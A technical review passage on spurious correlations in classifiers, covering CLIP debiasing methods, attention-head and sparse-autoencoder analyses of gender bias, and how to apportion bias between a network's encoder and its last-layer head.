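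Part of the problem is that the language model proposes the wrong bias features. The object beside the car was added by image editing, so a language model has no basis for proposing it. But even with the true bias features, PRISM and PRISM-mini still did worse than the plain classifier. Mertia and colleagues note that the text directions for the two bias features have a cosine similarity of 0.58, and they suggest that removing one leaves part of the other behind. This doesn't explain why a method that removes the whole plane containing both directions fails. Another explanation they mention is that removal also destroys information about the class. This fits the fall in PRISM's overall accuracy, from 81.2% without correction to 67.9% with the true bias features.

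Their own method starts from distances in CLIP's feature space. Two images with the same class and background have an average cosine similarity of 0.630. If only the background differs, the similarity is 0.589, and if only the class differs, it is 0.584. Changing the background therefore lowers the similarity almost as much as changing the class.

As a result, images of different classes that lie very close together usually share a bias feature. In the training set, 94.8% of the 986 most similar cross-class pairs share the background, the object or both, compared with 18.1% of all cross-class pairs. Finding these pairs requires only class labels and the similarities between images.

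The method then learns a matrix W that multiplies every feature vector x. Training pushes apart very similar pairs from different classes and pulls together dissimilar pairs from the same class. It stops moving a pair once the pair's similarity reaches a set margin.

Suppose an encoder outputs (c, 2s). A waterbird and a landbird, both on water, have features (1, 2) and (−1, 2), with a cosine of 0.6. A waterbird on water and a waterbird on land have a cosine of −0.6. If W shrinks the second feature to a quarter of its size, the two cosines swap, so birds of the same kind on different backgrounds become more similar than birds of different kinds on the same background.

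Both halves of the training are necessary. In a single run, worst-group accuracy was 83.9% with both, 48.4% with pushing alone and 6.5% with pulling alone.

This result says more about the head than the paper's title suggests. Under the text rule with two classes, the corrected classifier compares Wx with two text vectors t₁ and t₂. Its decision depends only on the sign of

(Wx) · (t₁ − t₂) = x · Wᵀ(t₁ − t₂).

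That is a linear head on the original features, with weights Wᵀ(t₁ − t₂), so a linear head on frozen CLIP features can reach 81.2% accuracy in the worst group. The plain classifier's 38.7% is therefore due mainly to the weights it learned on biased data, as in the DFR experiments. Mertia and colleagues do not report results for a head fitted on balanced groups, which could show whether the features allow even higher worst-group accuracy.

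The choice of encoder still matters. A plain linear head scored 62.9% with SigLIP, another encoder trained on images and text, and 80.7% with DINOv3, which was trained on images alone. The method raised these scores to 87.1% and 83.9% in single runs. DINOv3 has no text encoder, so the methods that depend on text cannot use it.

Text-based correction can also fall short on datasets with only one bias feature. On Waterbirds, a plain linear head on CLIP reached 73.7%, while all four earlier methods scored lower with a linear head, between 60.9% and 70.6%. PRISM did help on two other datasets, one of actions and one of faces. Mertia and colleagues' method reached 80.0% on Waterbirds with a linear head, well below the 92.9% that DFR achieved with a ResNet-50 and balanced data. Their method also requires tuning two thresholds and two margins for each dataset, and it still needs some group labels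 if worst-group accuracy guides the tuning.

### Gender and age in CLIP's attention heads

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the encoder that carry demographic information. An attention head is a component of a transformer layer that gathers information from different parts of the image, and is unrelated to a classification head. The CLIP model in this study has 384 attention heads, and each adds its own contribution to the final feature vector.

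The classifier chose among 42 occupations by comparing images with text descriptions. It labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors. To find the attention heads responsible, Yasser and colleagues checked whether each head's output was closer to words for gender or to words for the occupation. They then replaced each suspect head's output with its average over all images, which removes the information specific to any one image.

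They measured bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 if the predicted occupation is unrelated to gender and 1 if the association is perfect. Replacing four attention heads lowered the average V from 0.381 to 0.362, while replacing random sets of four heads from the same layers left it at 0.381. Overall accuracy rose from 64.3% to 64.7%.

The average effect is small, but replacing the output of just one attention head in the last layer raised the share of female doctors classified correctly from 13.4% to 26.3%. Replacing the outputs of all four heads raised it to 29.6%, though 55.3% of female doctors were still labelled as nurses. Accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points, so the correction partly moved errors from one occupation to the other.

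The same procedure hardly worked for age. Replacing three suspect heads lowered V only from 0.224 to 0.222 and slightly increased the bias for security guards, the occupation with the largest age difference. Information about age may be spread over more of the network, or the text descriptions may be a poor way to find it.

The comparison with random heads also somewhat favors the selected heads. Yasser and colleagues searched 2,400 combinations of selection thresholds for the lowest V on the same images, but did no such search for the random sets.

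### Do sparse autoencoders isolate a bias feature?

The studies that use sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activity into many features, examine something closer to an ordinary language model because the method leaves the model's weights unchanged. If one small set of these features carried gender and another carried profession, removing the gender features would correct a biased classifier without harming it.

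The benchmark suite *SAEBench* (2025) includes a test of this, called *spurious correlation removal*:

1. Fit a linear probe to predict profession from a language model's activations, using texts in which profession and gender go together. For example, all the doctors might be men.
2. Find the autoencoder features that contribute most to a second probe, which predicts gender.
3. Set those features to zero and test the first probe on balanced data.

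*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) specifies that the first probe stays unchanged after the removal. Unlike DFR, this test keeps a biased head and changes the features. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that the removal restores. If the correlation lowered accuracy from 90% to 60% and the removal raises it to 70%, the score is 0.33.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the test on a widely used autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B. The average score was 0.17 with ten features removed and 0.35 with 500, so most of the lost accuracy did not return.

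Chanin's main result is that the score is unreliable, so it is weak evidence that the model or the autoencoder mixes gender with profession. He built artificial data with known features, trained 35 autoencoders on it, and constructed a perfect autoencoder that used the true features. With ten features removed, the perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of the trained ones. With 500 removed, better autoencoders tended to score worse (a rank correlation of −0.64). One possible reason is that a perfect autoencoder needs only one feature for the bias attribute, so removing ten also removes nine that carry something else. Chanin recommends not using the test.

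Small differences on this benchmark are therefore hard to interpret. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) report that their way of training autoencoders improves the score consistently on the small language model Pythia 160M, but on Gemma 2 2B only when more than about 110 features are active at a time. These improvements may reflect a cleaner separation of gender from profession, or only how the score behaves.

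### Generated text

The benchmark tests a probe on Gemma 2 2B's activations, not the text the model generates. The closest results to a test of generation come from Tiwari and colleagues, who changed Gemma-2-9B's true-or-false answers by removing features. Those answers are the model's own outputs, but each is a single choice between two fixed options.

Ravuru and Srivastava also searched for surface patterns in RewardBench2, a dataset for evaluating the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. It contains chatbot responses and marks which response to each prompt is preferred. In one part of the dataset, the odds of rejection were 6.4 times as high for responses of more than 300 words. In the part on safety, apologetic words strongly predicted that a response was preferred. The researchers did not test whether any reward model or chatbot relies on these correlations.

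The division into encoder and head is also less useful for a model that generates text. For each new token, its last layer scores every token in the vocabulary, about 128,000 in Llama 3.2. A conversation has no single correct label, so it is unclear which groups a developer should balance. The model uses the same layer for every task, so refitting it to remove one bias feature could change everything else the model writes.

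## How can one tell which part of a given model is at fault?

To estimate how much of a classifier's bias comes from each part, a developer can compare three models:

- the model as trained;
- the same encoder with a new head, fitted on balanced data;
- a reference model of the same design, trained on data in which the bias feature does not predict the label.

The encoder has not changed, so any improvement from the new head is attributed to a fault in the old head. Any remaining gap between the model with the new head and the reference model is attributed to the encoder.

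### Two measures, two answers

On Chew and Wang's stacked digits and photographs, the Core Effect Percentage (CEP) of the output was 69.9% for the trained network, 81.6% for the same network with a new head, and 95.6% for the reference network. The head accounts for 11.7 points, or 46%, of the 25.7-point gap between the trained and reference networks, and the encoder accounts for the other 14.0. If the measure is instead the share of the heat map that falls on the object, the three figures are 66.8%, 70.0% and 91.0%, and the head accounts for only 13% of the gap.

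On Waterbirds, a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. The network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on balanced backgrounds reached 91.9%, so none of the original model's shortfall on this measure can be attributed to its encoder.

However, the Waterbirds figures come from separate experiments. The balanced network trained for half as many epochs as the biased one, with a weight penalty ten times as strong. When the biased network had that stronger penalty, a new head reached only 88.0%, so the encoder would account for about four points of the gap.

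In the ColorMNIST experiment, all three figures come from the same set-up:

| Share of training images with the class's usual colour | Gap between trained and reference network | Part closed by a new head |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9.4 points | 93% |
| 95% | 53.7 points | 95% |
| 99.5% | 94.5 points | 85% |
| 100% | 94.5 points | 82% |

The measures differ mainly because accuracy changes only when a decision flips, while any influence on the scores affects CEP. Let the core feature c and the bias feature s each be +1 or −1. Suppose the trained model's score is c + 3s, the score with a new head is 3c + s, and the reference model's score is c. If each swap reverses a feature's sign, the CEPs are 25%, 75% and 100%, in that order, so the head's share of the fault is two thirds. Worst-group accuracy is 0%, 100% and 100%, so by that measure the head's share is 100%.

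A bias feature's influence can matter later even if it doesn't affect accuracy now. If blur in a photograph cut the core signal to a quarter of its strength, the score 3c + s would become 0.75c + s, and the bias feature would decide the class.

The measure may not explain the whole contrast, because the encoders differ too. The Dominoes network started from random weights, and the Waterbirds network started from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

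### Exchanging the other part

One can also keep the reference model's encoder and train a new head on the skewed data. If the head is the main source of bias, this combination should be almost as biased as the original model.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, made both exchanges. They fine-tuned four pretrained image networks on Waterbirds, on CelebA and on CIFAR-10 photographs with a handwritten digit blended into one corner. In the skewed training sets, they made the bias feature match the label in 127 of every 128 images, altering images where necessary. They trained each pair of heads alongside a shared encoder, so both heads could adapt as the encoder's features developed.

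For ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, the error rate on balanced test images was 2.1% after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training. The exchanges account for these shares of the gap:

| Exchange | ResNet-18 on Waterbirds | All 12 combinations of network and dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained head on the skewed encoder: share of the gap it closes | 67% | 67–88% |
| Skew-trained head on the clean encoder: share of the gap it creates | 0.4% | 0–18% |

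The head is responsible for two thirds of the gap or almost none of it, depending on the exchange. Both results can hold because the errors require an encoder that makes the background easy to use and a head that uses it, so correcting either part removes most of the errors. The three-way comparison therefore shows how much a new head can repair, but not how much of the bias the original head caused.

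A clean encoder does not always protect the head from biased data this well. The highest figures in the second row come from CelebA. In the BiasFlow experiments, a head fitted on biased CelebA data did badly even on an encoder trained with Group DRO, but that encoder was also trained on skewed data.

The encoder's percentage share of the gap can also fall while its part grows in points. For DeiT-Ti, a small image transformer, on the photographs with digits, the clean-trained head closed 64% of the gap when 15 of every 16 images were skewed and 81% when 127 of every 128 were. But the gap grew from 5.2 to 14.1 points, so the part attributed to the encoder rose from about 1.9 to 2.7 points.

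Most of the encoder's share of the fault lies in the layers close to the head. Training the encoder's last block together with the head on clean data closed 92% to 99% of the gap. Accuracy fell when Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last block, probably because they had far fewer images.

### Too few balanced images

If the new head is worse than it could be, the encoder looks at fault. The most common cause of a weak head is too little balanced data.

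Suppose an encoder has d features, each with noise of variance 1, and the two class means lie at a distance of 2 on either side of zero. The best linear head classifies 97.7% of examples correctly. A simple head estimated from n balanced examples, by averaging each feature vector times its label, has an accuracy of about

Φ(4/√(4 + d/n)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 and the 532 images of a balanced Waterbirds subset, this is 92.3%. The example contains no bias feature at all, yet the comparison would charge more than five points to the encoder.

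Refitting the head on half of the images is a useful check on whether more data would help. In this example, accuracy would fall to 87.9%, which suggests that it would. With ten times as many images, accuracy would be 97.2%.

Real heads vary for the same reason. In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) fitted heads on half of the CelebA validation set. That half contains about 91 blond men. A head fitted on one balanced subset reached 84.1% worst-group accuracy, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Averaging ten such heads gave 87.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

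No fixed number of examples is enough for every encoder. Five group-labelled images were too few for DFR on Waterbirds, but about 90 per group were enough to reach 87% to 89% on CelebA.

A noisy head may also explain part of the 14 points attributed to Chew and Wang's encoder, but not all of them, because attention pooling closed nearly the whole gap with the same 1,000 images.

The reference model also needs enough training data. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a whole ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on only the balanced validation images. It reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, about four points below DFR on each. If that network were the reference, the biased encoder's estimated contribution to the error would be negative.

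### The penalty and the form of the head

DFR's penalty on the absolute size of the weights favours encoders that keep core and bias features in separate units. Suppose one encoder has a unit for the core feature c and another for the bias feature s, while a second encoder has units c + s and c − s, all rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 as DFR does. To output c, the head needs a single weight of 1 with the separate units, but two weights of 0.71 with the mixed ones. The penalty is 41% higher for the mixed encoder, although both encoders contain the same information. A penalty on squared weights is the same for both.

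A squared penalty can also do worse than an absolute one. When Stromberg and colleagues refit the head using a method that needs no group labels, switching from the absolute to the squared penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.5% to 89.5% on Waterbirds, from 83.5% to 82.6% on CelebA and from 81.6% to 75.0% on CivilComments. The encoder was the same under both penalties, so it makes sense to try both and keep the better head before concluding that the encoder is at fault.

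A linear head also misses core information that the encoder mixes nonlinearly. In the Dominoes experiment, adding a layer to the head raised the head's share of the gap from 46% to 51% by CEP, but from 13% to 65% by the heat-map measure. Whether to attribute the extra repair to the head or the encoder is partly a matter of definition, because a large enough head could do the work of a whole network. Anyone making a claim about the encoder should therefore specify what kind of head failed.

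### Held-out data that differ in other ways

The new head may improve for reasons unrelated to the bias feature. The data used to train it can be more recent than the original training data, as in FMOW, or have a different balance of classes, as in the skin-lesion experiment of Le and colleagues.

A fourth model, with a new head fitted on held-out data in the original group proportions, helps to separate these effects. Any gain from this head comes from something other than group balance. On CelebA, LaBonte and colleagues measured 41.9% with such a head and 87.0% with balanced groups, so balance explains nearly all of the gain.

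The reference model has a similar problem. Its Waterbirds training set, which has balanced backgrounds, contains about ten times as many waterbirds on land as the original. Some of the model's advantage may therefore come from training on more of these birds rather than from separating bird and background more cleanly.

### Wrong group labels

A few wrong group labels can undo most of the balancing. Suppose a held-out set has 500 waterbirds, 475 on water and 25 on land, and 10% of the background labels are wrong. About 23 of the birds on land keep the correct label, while about 48 of those on water are labelled "land". About two thirds of the birds labelled as the minority group then belong to the majority.

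Stromberg and colleagues derive the general result for two classes of equal size. If each minority group is a share π of the data and a share p of the bias labels is wrong, each minority group's true share after balancing is

(1 − p)π/(4q) + pπ/(4(½ − q)), where q = (1 − p)π + p(½ − π).

The middle column below applies this formula to a set in which the bias feature originally matches the label in 95% of images. The last column gives their measurements on CelebA, where the group sizes are different:

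| Wrong bias labels | Bias feature matches the label after "balancing" | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 87.3% |
| 5% | 75% | 83.8% |
| 10% | 84% | 79.2% |
| 20% | 91% | 77.3% |

A developer who didn't know about the wrong labels could mistake this loss of up to ten points for an encoder fault. Giving small groups more weight does not avoid the problem. Stromberg and colleagues prove that, for a simple model with squared loss and unlimited data, weighting and subsampling lose the same amount of accuracy, and neither does better than ERM when half the labels are wrong.

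Noise in the group labels hardly matters on Waterbirds, where bird and background are already unrelated in the validation set. It could be common in other datasets, since Stromberg and colleagues cite evidence that people label up to 40% of images incorrectly in some datasets, and they expect similar error rates for group labels.

Their own method, RAD-UW, offers a way to check whether the group labels are at fault, because it needs them only for tuning. It fits a heavily penalised head on the skewed held-out data, treats the examples that this head misclassifies as the minority, and gives them more weight in a second fit. On CelebA, RAD-UW reached 83.5%, while balancing reached 79.2% when 10% of the labels were wrong. If a method of this kind beats ordinary balancing on the same frozen encoder, the group labels are a likely cause.

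Wrong class labels are a separate problem. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) assumes an encoder trained on clean labels, and suggests that features are typically robust to wrong labels anyway. But flipped labels damaged the encoder in Ye and colleagues' Waterbirds experiments, which is a reason not to rely on that robustness.

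### Bias features that nobody labelled

The three-way comparison can completely miss a bias feature that no one has labelled. We can add a second bias feature u to the earlier least-squares example with a noisy core feature (v = 1). Features s and u each match the class label in 95% of examples, independently of each other within each class, but only s is labelled.

The trained head gives the core feature a weight of 0.09 and each bias feature 0.45. After balancing on s, the new head ignores s but raises the weight on u to 0.76, with 0.16 on the core feature. If u still matches the label in 95% of the test data, the accuracies are:

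| Test examples | Trained head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| s misleading (the labelled minority) | 80% | 95% |
| u misleading, s helpful | 84% | 0.01% |

The new head succeeds by the usual measure, with 95% accuracy in every labelled group, but the classifier has become useless for the examples in the second row. A reference model trained on data balanced only for s would rely on u in the same way, so there would be no gap to attribute to the encoder.

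How much damage this does depends on which feature lacks labels. *MiMu* (2025) reports experiments in which image models relied strongly on backgrounds and only weakly on added watermarks. Balancing only the watermarks would leave the stronger shortcut, the background, in place.

*ShortcutProbe* (2025) searches the encoder's features, without group labels, for possible shortcuts, then uses what it finds to retrain the last layer. If a developer already suspects a particular feature, it is simpler to change that feature in test images and see whether the predictions change.
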